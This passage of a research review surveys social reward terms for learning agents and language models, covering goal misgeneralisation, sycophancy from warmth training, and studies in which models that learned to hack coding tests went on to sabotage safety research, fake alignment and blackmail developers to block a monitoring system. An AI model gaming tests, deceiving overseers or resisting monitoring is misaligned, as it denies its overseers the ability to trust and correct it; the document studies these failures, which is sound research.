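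In the first two studies, people tended to prefer agents that they rated as less competent, and they liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the steady one. This may be because a selfish agent that makes random moves takes fewer of the other player's coins. Some people wrote angrily about the selfish agents, and others felt guilty about taking coins from agents that were too nice to them.

The studies are good evidence that an SVO term can make an agent a more welcome partner in this game. They do not test long relationships, in which people have time to learn that they can take a 45° agent's coins. A designer should therefore record how often people exploit the agent, as well as whether they choose it again.

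McKee and colleagues suggest that agents could optimise for people's preferences, but warn that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. An agent trained on warmth ratings might learn to seem kind without being useful, so the ratings are safer as a test than as another reward.

### The tests in order

| Test | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal agents | Returns, activity and beam hits for each type of agent | One type stops working or attacks the other |
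| Ranking of outcomes | Agreement between each agent's training reward and the designer | The reward favours an outcome that is worse for everyone |
| Origin of the reward | Objective and training return, in harder settings too | Training return rises while the objective falls |
| Bad starts and mixed groups | Worst run, and collective return at each share of agents with the term | Agents stay in a bad equilibrium, or a mixed group does worse than a selfish one |
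| Unfamiliar partners | Visitors' and hosts' returns for each kind of host | Strangers exploit the agents, or lose by meeting them |
| People | Scores, ratings, exploitation and choice of partner | People avoid the agent or take advantage of it |

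## Finding out what the agent has come to value

An agent can pass all of these tests and still leave the designer unsure why it cooperates. Suppose an agent trained with a social term reliably cleans the river. It may be pursuing the other agents' welfare, or it may be pursuing the signal, which is the number the program adds to its reward. Or it may have picked up habits that happened to earn reward in training, such as heading for the river whenever waste is in view. All three lead to the same behaviour in training, so to tell them apart the designer has to change something and see what the agent does.

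### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the designer has switched learning off, so the agent can act only on what it has already learned.

| The agent… | Term removed | Partners change | Signal corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pursues others' welfare | Keeps helping | Helps in whatever way the new partners need | Goes by what the others really get |
| pursues the signal | Stops, if it can tell that the signal has gone | Does whatever raises the signal, useful or not | Goes by the false signal |
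| has habits | Acts as before | Repeats the old actions, even if they no longer help | Acts as before |

Removing the social term from the reward is a weak test when learning is off. In the usual set-up, the reward goes to the learning algorithm, and the policy receives only the image. The agent would therefore act exactly as before, whichever explanation is true.

The agent can respond to the signal only if it can see the signal or something correlated with it, so a designer could show each agent's recent earnings as a bar on the screen during training. At test time, the designer shows a long bar for a partner that has eaten nothing. A guilty agent that still leaves apples for this partner is responding to what the partner has eaten, while one that takes them is probably responding to the bar.

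Leaving learning on doesn't solve the problem. If helping costs extrinsic reward, further training without the term discourages it, whatever the agent was pursuing.

### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a small model of how a child might keep a caregiver's values after the caregiver has gone. A learner moves around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random positions. It can turn on the spot without penalty or move forward for a penalty of 0.045. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 each time it reaches the green square, and then a new grid appears. Each episode lasts 20 steps.

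While the caregiver was present, the learner improved until it was close to optimal. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes and training continued, performance rapidly fell to zero. With the caregiver present, walking to a green square four steps away earned 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Without the caregiver, the same walk earned −0.18 and turning on the spot earned 0, so the best policy was to stop walking to the square. We therefore can't tell from the collapse whether the learner had been pursuing the square or the reward, or had only a habit of walking towards green things.

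Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner an internal model of the social reward. This is a neural network that takes in the situation and the learner's action and predicts what the caregiver would give. It learns only from rewards that the learner received while the caregiver was present. Because most steps earned nothing, the researchers balanced the training examples so that rewarded steps were not too rare. The learner's full reward is

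extrinsic reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Learners with the internal model kept reaching the green square as often as learners whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal model also helped in harder grids. Learners trained for 6,000 episodes with one obstacle, then for another 6,000 with five obstacles, where their only reward came from the internal model. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then measured how much reward the caregiver would have given them in 100 new episodes. These learners scored significantly higher than learners whose policies stayed fixed after the first stage (p < 0.05). Their scores did not differ significantly from those of learners that trained on the caregiver's true reward in the harder grids (p = 0.32), although a test with ten runs could easily miss a modest difference.

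The reward model could carry over to new layouts more easily than the policy because its task is simpler. It only has to detect that a step reaches the green square, while the policy has to find a route there. If the reward model still works in a new layout, researchers can use it to retrain a policy that fails there.

The method depends on the quality of that model. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached fewer green squares because it had learned to move in loops that the model wrongly rewarded. Even a small error can cause this. If the model predicts 0.06 for turning on a certain square, turning there for a whole 20-step episode earns 1.2, while reaching five green squares, each four steps away, earns 5 × 0.22 = 1.1.

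### Learning to help

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether the internal model could preserve helping. In this task, a boulder blocks a second player's only path to the green square. The second player is scripted to walk to the square if there is a route and to stand still otherwise. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere. The caregiver rewards the learner when the second player reaches the square.

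The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. Learners without the internal model stopped helping, while those with it kept clearing the path in new grids.

This is good evidence that a stored reward model can keep helpful behaviour going, but it does not show that the learner cares about the other player. Every grid required the same kind of help, so a learner that only wanted to move boulders would have behaved in much the same way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recognise this ambiguity, and rewarded the other player's arrival because a reward for moving the boulder would have taught the learner that moving boulders was the goal.

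A better test would include grids where the boulder is not in the way, or where moving it would block the other player. The task also isn't a social dilemma, because helping takes the learner a few extra steps and the other player can't exploit the learner.

### Pursuing something that went with the reward

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent pursues the wrong goal even though its reward is correct, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's hacked learner had a faulty reward. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.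 Some even tried to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory. An agent in Cleanup could come to pursue cleaning in the same way if a clean river always led to more reward in training.

The parts of a single agent can also learn different goals. In the game where agents were rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the critic gave high values to images of the end of the level. In a test with 950 images, whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let agents walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there. Instead, agents kept going right in all 114 cases where they reached the wall, which shows that the policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued.

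Before concluding that an agent has the wrong goal, a designer has to rule out incompetence. Langosco and colleagues test whether some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule with no goal does. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and they note that the framework does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

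The designer also needs to know how often the right outcome would happen by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication of the coin experiment, the trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of hazards. For a social term, the matching baseline is how often selfish agents help others by accident.

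In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied training again corrected the goal, where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level also found it elsewhere. However, training examples that separate two goals can have too little effect if they are rare. If helping is useless in 1% of episodes and lowers an agent's return by 5 points in each of them, always helping lowers its average return by only 0.05 points.

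*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In this example, the shortfall would be 5 instead of 0.05. The paper proves that this objective resists goal misgeneralisation, while maximising the average return does not when the situations that reveal the wrong goal are rare enough. The designer still has to include those situations in the set of possible ones.

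### What survives a second stage of training

Designers sometimes train with a social term first and remove it later, so it matters whether goals learned early last. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object as the goal. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

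The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, though nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. In 89.73% of the pairs the researchers had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

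Agents also kept some preferences from the first stage, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the second goal's new features. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum only until it is high enough.

Suppose the required value is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training on it raises red to 3 and diamond to 1. The agent now values the red cross at 5 and the red diamond at 4, although the red diamond was its most recent goal.

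Some features were easier for the real agents to learn than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. A version of the model that ignored training order predicted choices almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young used one kind of network and ran each training sequence once.

These lasting preferences seem to conflict with the rapid unlearning in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grids. The difference may come from what the second stage penalised. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learners were penalised for every step towards the green square and got no reward in return. In the mazes that Brown and Young used to study lasting preferences, the old object was absent from the second stage, so nothing discouraged pursuing it. If the same is true of social terms, removing one may quickly undo cleaning that lowers the agent's own reward, but leave behind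 tendencies that later training never tests, such as how the agent treats a kind of partner it no longer meets.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Researchers disagree about what reward does to an agent. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it and need not become the agent's goal. The argument mainly concerns methods such as PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that both Langosco and colleagues and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used. In simplified form, these methods change the network in proportion to

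(return received − return expected) × gradient of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Reward affects only the size and sign of the change, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward. If the network was responding to waste in the river when it chose a rewarded action, the update strengthens that response.

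Turner argues that although training selects agents for high reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. For example, if only green squares earn reward, training cannot favour an agent that wants reward over one that wants green squares. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want things other than reproduction.

Turner allows for exceptions, such as an idealised agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward. Turner also accepts that a language model may already have thoughts about reward from pretraining, and that later training could reinforce them.

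In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers a hypothetical future AI that makes plans and uses a critic to judge them, and argues that the reward function keeps shaping the AI's motives for as long as it learns. Each reward moves the critic's estimates closer to the reward function, including the function's mistakes. For example, if people's feedback is part of the reward, the AI might learn to force them to give good feedback. Stopping the updates early would limit this, but the AI's motives would then depend on the order of its experiences and might generalize badly to new situations.

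Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment supports Byrnes on one point. Their agent had learned to reach green squares, but further training on a faulty reward drew it away from them. Turner can explain this too, since the agent could have entered a loop by chance and had that behaviour reinforced. The experiment shows that training can teach an agent to exploit a reward error it comes across, but not that the agent wanted reward.

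Turner and Byrnes are also partly talking about different systems. The agents that ran through the wall ignored their critic's preference, but a planner that used the same critic to choose its destination would have stopped at the wall. So what the critic has learned matters much more for the systems Byrnes describes.

Both also accept that an agent may avoid experiences that would change its motives. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never tries cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. They still disagree about how often capable agents will avoid such experiences and how far continued learning will pull them towards the reward.

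One experiment could help distinguish the two views. The designer builds an environment with a known loophole, such as a switch that raises the reward without helping anyone. Agents learn what the switch does to the environment but never receive the reward for using it. The designer then turns learning off and offers the agents a choice between the switch and the real task. If Turner is right, they will usually choose the task. Choosing the switch would be evidence that reward has become a goal.

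The designer then turns learning back on and lets some agents explore the switch. If the agents with the most varied experience become the most likely to use it, this result supports Byrnes's claim about continued learning. The designer should run both parts with PPO agents and with planners.

De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that, for natural agents such as people, a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, much as the light reaching the eye is evidence about distance. Such an agent would ignore a reward signal it knew to be false, as people can discount an optical illusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no step for discounting false signals. Even on de Font-Reaulx's account, learning from a systematically misleading signal, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, may not lead to the right values.

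### Sympathy and approval as designs

Byrnes thinks that human social drives could suggest better reward functions. One argument is a thought experiment in which a person can press a button that gets their spouse a small treat but destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. Most people would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. Byrnes attributes this to an unpleasant reward signal that the brain produces at the mere thought of the victims. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour would have no such signal, so a penalty for stealing would in practice penalize only getting caught.

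According to Byrnes, people have a learned detector for other people. It updates when someone is physically present, but it also responds to thoughts of someone who is absent. Compassion can therefore persist through long periods when nobody is there to reward it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's reward model similarly learns only while the caregiver is present and keeps supplying reward afterwards, but it responds to events in the grid, not to the learner's thoughts.

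In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving an AI two human drives. Sympathy reward is positive when the AI believes someone it regards as a friend feels good, and negative when it believes they feel bad. Approval reward works the same way but applies when that person is thinking about the AI. Sympathy reward resembles a bonus for others' rewards, and approval reward resembles the reputation term in Cleanup, but Byrnes's two rewards depend on what the AI believes rather than on numbers from a simulator.

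Byrnes expects sympathy alone to go wrong. An AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might keep people permanently drugged. In humans, approval counteracts this by leading people to take pride in honesty and in respecting others' wishes.

Byrnes also gives reasons to doubt the combination. The AI might care about the wrong things, for example by ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Approval might also work only while the AI has some chance of getting caught, and a very powerful AI could eliminate that chance. As a counterexample, Byrnes notes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who cannot catch anyone.

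Nobody has built the kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind, so these are untested proposals. But researchers could test part of the worry in a simple game. They could train agents with an approval term in their reward while observers are sometimes present, then remove the observers and let the agents keep learning. The most important measure is whether agents still follow the rules when breaking them would earn more reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's boulder task does not test this, because the learner had little to gain by refusing to help.

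### Looking for goals inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the situations their designer thinks of. Another approach is to look for the goal inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read an agent's plans for the squares of a board, although the agent's algorithm has no separate planning component. The study also checked whether the agent represented the plans or the probes computed them.

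Goals can be harder to identify from a network's activations. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer network to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. A probe's accuracy at identifying the current subgoal rose from 30% to only about 50% around the middle of the network.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and its multi-step plans from its internal activations. The probes recovered more of the longer plan before the model reasoned about its next move, and more about the next action afterwards. Irrelevant objects that looked like goals still affected the agent's behaviour, so knowing that it represents the right goal is not enough to predict what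 it will do.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers failed. The paper argues that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so those sets may share no pattern that a classifier could find. This does not contradict the successful probes, which read a network's activity in a particular situation, not its weights. But it is a reason not to expect one probe to find the goal in every agent.

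Social terms in the reward also make probe results harder to interpret. An inequity-averse agent's critic has to predict a reward that depends on what others earn, so a probe may well find the others' earnings in the critic's activity. This would be true whether the agent pursued the others' welfare, pursued the reward signal or had only habits.

A more informative experiment would alter the network's activity so that it represents a rich partner as poor. If the agent then leaves apples for that partner, the representation affects its choices. But the agent might still be responding to the partner's earnings only because they used to predict its own penalty.

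### What nobody has shown for social terms

No published experiment on inequity aversion, SVO or the influence reward has established which of the three explanations is right. The existing results fit more than one of them:

- Guilty agents gave apples away in the button games, but the guilt penalty was part of their training there. The delayed-penalty experiment tested how agents learn, not what they pursue afterwards.
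- Agents with high SVO targets cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma whatever their partner did. This fits both unconditional concern for others and a fixed habit.
- Agents with a 45° SVO target avoided taking coins from people they had never trained with. They may have cared about the other player's score, or they may have learned to leave coins of one colour alone.
- Influential agents sent useful signals, but nobody has tested whether they would choose influence over usefulness in a new situation.

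In the coin game, the designer can run a simple first test by turning learning off and removing the other player from the grid. Taking that player's coins still earns the agent 1 point each but now harms nobody. If the agent keeps avoiding them, it has probably just learned to avoid their colour. If it starts taking them, its restraint depends on the other player being there, which rules out a habit based on colour alone but does not prove concern for that player's welfare.

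The designer should check that the agent still collects its own coins, because an empty grid may confuse it. The designer should also give the same test to agents trained without a social term, to show how much behaviour changes for other reasons. In a harder version, the designer would train agents with partners of many colours and then introduce a partner of a new colour. An agent that avoids the new partner's coins has learned something more general than a list of colours to leave alone.

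## Social rewards in language-model agents

A network trained from scratch on Coins learns about other players only from the game, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text in which people share, bargain, retaliate and accuse one another of unfairness. A social reward can therefore strengthen behaviour the language model already produces, as well as teach new behaviour. It may also strengthen other things the model associates with that behaviour, which the designer did not mean to reward.

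### How reward changes what a model already does

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the original model gives answer a, r(a) for the reward, and κ for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − κ × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that the influence reward uses. The best policy is

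π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/κ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward therefore multiplies the odds that the model started with.

Suppose cooperating earns 2 more than defecting. With κ = 1, the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that originally cooperated half the time ends up cooperating 88% of the time, while one that started at 5% ends up at 28%. With κ = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and both models end up above 99.9%. So when the penalty is strong, models that start out different can still behave very differently after training on the same social reward. A weak penalty makes the starting point matter less, but training can still fail to find an answer the model almost never tries.

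### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave a language model rewards based on deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the total welfare it produces. They had developed these rewards in 2023 and 2024 for agents without language that played matrix games.

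Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model small enough to run on a personal device, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt contained the payoff table and both players' last moves. It labeled the moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect) and did not name the game, so that the model would not just repeat material about the prisoner's dilemma from its earlier training data. The opponent was either a program that copied the model's last move or another language model in training. The researchers averaged the results over five training runs of 1,000 episodes each.

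| Reward | What a valid answer earns |
|---|---|
| Game | Own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the opponent's payoff |
| Game and deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated |

An invalid answer earned −6 under all four.

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with λ = 1. Cooperating then earns 6, compared with 4 for defecting, if the opponent cooperates, and 4 compared with 2 if the opponent defects. The deontological reward requires knowing only the opponent's last move, but like the reputation term, it depends on which actions the designer counts.

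Together, the game payoff and the rule favour copying the opponent's last move. Defecting always gains the model 1 in the current round, but it incurs a penalty of 3 only if the opponent has just cooperated.

Against the copying program, the models learned the following:

- With the game reward, the model learned to defect.
- With the deontological reward, it avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time. It also came to prefer cooperating in general, although the reward gave it no reason to cooperate after a defection.
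- With the utilitarian reward, it learned mutual cooperation.
- With the combined reward, it cooperated about half the time and rarely broke the rule. Two copiers whose first moves are random would also cooperate half the time on average.

When two language models trained together, the results were similar, except that models with the utilitarian or combined reward defected slightly more.

As in the repeated games described earlier, a player who looks ahead does better by cooperating with a copier, although Tennant and colleagues describe defection against it as a classic Nash equilibrium. The training probably credited each answer only with its immediate payoff, which would turn the repeated game into a series of one-shot games. In that case, the moral rewards partly made up for learning that ignored later rounds, and an algorithm that counted those rounds might have produced cooperation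 without them.

The prompt also asked which action the model would take to achieve "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward was moral. If the model read this as its own score, the moral rewards also trained it to disregard part of its instructions. A designer can avoid this by matching the prompt to the reward.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. The models partly unlearned their selfish strategy. Tennant and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean a change in the model's priorities, not a loss of knowledge. By the end of training, these models cooperated less than models trained with a moral reward throughout, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

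A further test suggests that some effects of the selfish training persisted. The researchers gave the models a prompt that mentioned a game and the opponent's last move but no payoffs. Models trained only on the deontological reward were more likely than chance to cooperate after the opponent cooperated. Those that had first trained on the game reward were instead more likely than chance to defect after the opponent defected, as were the purely selfish models. Brown and Young similarly found that agents in mazes kept some preferences from an earlier stage of training.

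### What transferred to other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other matrix games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4". The table gives the two players' combined payoff in one round.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
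| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The deontological models almost always followed their rule in the new games. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly all the time, whatever the payoffs. In Defective Coordination, cooperating with a random opponent produces an average total payoff of 1, while defecting produces 4. The utilitarian models had therefore learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total payoff, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. The two goals had always favoured the same move in the prisoner's dilemma.

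The utilitarian models followed the deontological rule about as well as the models trained on that rule, because an agent that always cooperates cannot break a rule against defecting. A low rate of violations is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule itself.

The models had also learned to choose particular labels, so when Tennant and colleagues restored the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish models appeared very moral and the others appeared less moral. The new labels do not fully solve this problem, since "action3" comes before "action4" just as "action1" comes before "action2".

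The models' choices also depended on position in the payoff table. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns, the selfish models seemed more cooperative than the moral ones. The selfish models still chose the move in the bottom-left corner as often as before, but that move now meant cooperating. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

The models' strategies transferred well to a prompt that described the payoffs in sentences. When the prompt described flatmates deciding whether to clean, or named the prisoner's dilemma without giving payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned towards the behaviour that training had rewarded.

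These experiments do not show whether the rewards selected an existing disposition or built a new one. Before training, the model mostly failed to give valid answers to the structured prompt, so its original preferences in the game are unknown. Telling it to act as a deontologist or a utilitarian did not help, so there is also no useful comparison between training and prompting. A designer who repeats the experiment should start with a model that can answer reliably, and should record its choices before training. The tests should use the labels in both orders and include games in which cooperating makes the group worse off.

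### Training an assistant to leave choices to the user

Rewarding a model for helping a person can also lead it to take over decisions the person wanted to make. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in coding assistants, which often suggest a long block of code that implements the wrong thing. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

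The method starts from a version of empowerment that measures how much the next piece of text a person writes reveals about the later text. This mutual information cannot be larger than the uncertainty about the next piece:

I(next; later | text so far) ≤ H(next | text so far)

H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability used earlier. If the next piece is easy to predict, the person gains little influence by typing it, so the assistant might as well write it. Empower therefore trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above 2^(−η). The designer chooses η.

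With η = 0.32, the minimum probability is about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens (pieces of words or code) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. Their running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. Only the fourth is below the minimum, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

Empower uses the idea of empowerment to choose training examples, without giving the model a reward or using reinforcement learning. It is designed to learn from human-written text, but in the experiments another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the training solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Ellis and colleagues did not remove the incorrect solutions.

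*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* first tested the assistants with a simulated programmer on 554 problems. According to the 2025 preprint, Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The abstract of the 2026 conference version includes the main results of a study with 18 people, but not the 192% figure.

In that study, each person spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The baseline was an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

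| | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015 in a one-sided test, or about 0.03 in a two-sided one). People accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They may have preferred Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. A stronger test would compare it with an assistant trained to make equally short and infrequent suggestions without the empowerment rule. The simulated tests did compare Empower with models trained on continuations of fixed or random length, and Empower led to more correct programs.

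Predictability is also an imperfect guide to influence, because the inequality gives only an upper limit. Empower would leave a hard-to-predict variable name to the programmer, even if the name is unimportant, but would write a predictable line of code that may set an insecure default. A designer who cares about the user's control should therefore check which decisions the assistant makes, as well as how often people accept its suggestions. The objective also leaves out everyone except the user. The same omission led assistants to trap bystanders in the grid worlds described earlier.

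### Warmth, accuracy and false beliefs

Companies also train models to seem warm and friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this training changes what models tell people as well as how they say it. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. This was supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, so the models received no reward for warmth.

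The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase, adjusted for model and test, was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, apart from a drop in knowledge for Llama-8b, so a designer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

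Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' errors. But rewriting an answer to be cold may also make it clearer or more accurate, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of warmth.

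In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by fine-tuning models on the original answers without changing the answers' tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and three smaller models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
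|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 49 | 35 | 44 |

The warm models did no worse than those trained on the original tone on misconceptions, but they did worse on general knowledge in two of the three model families. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between long conversations in training and short factual questions in the tests. Their results show that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy without added warmth, but they do not refute the earlier study, which used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations.

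Their sycophancy test is also inconclusive, because the original models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time, and warmth could not have lowered that rate much.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth can still reduce honesty. They generated two sets of answers to the same 4,803 prompts. One set was warm throughout, and the other varied in tone by subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. They tested whether models trained on each set contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. The uniformly warm models scored 27%, 22% and 55% for honesty, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for the models with a varied tone. But the varied set also included firm answers to prompts that invited agreement, so it may have taught honesty directly.

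Shi and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in one preliminary experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but the model recalled fewer facts, became less honest about its beliefs and agreed with users slightly more often. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing a social reward term, but it comes from a single training run. A designer should repeat the experiment several times and add a control that removes only the empathy term.

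### When a flawed reward changes a model's wider conduct

In the warmth experiments, training for one trait reduced accuracy and honesty. The effects may be broader when a model learns to cheat to earn a reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests later sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow behaviour spreads in this way. The most reliable remedy in that study was to tell the models during training that the cheating was acceptable.

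In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect test cases, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions hinted at both methods. For comparison, they trained some models on a version in which neither method worked.

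Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules to gain influence. An automated auditor also tested the models in 101 longer scenarios. The overall misalignment score was the average of ten measures from these tests.

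By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores had risen. Models that did not learn to cheat showed no such increase. Other models were trained on the same flawed tasks with the added instruction "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." These models also cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated.

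Because the reward for each cheat was the same with or without the instruction, the difference suggests that the effect on wider conduct depends partly on how the model interprets its behaviour. A pretrained model may already associate cheating with dishonesty and other misconduct, so rewarding cheating can strengthen those too. An agent trained only on a grid game would have no such associations from text.

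Jose and Stastny tried to change the association before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others (p = 0.008).

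Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did work as intended, and models that learned to cheat went on to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. So designers should not rely on a model's stated approval of a social term to predict what training on that term will do.

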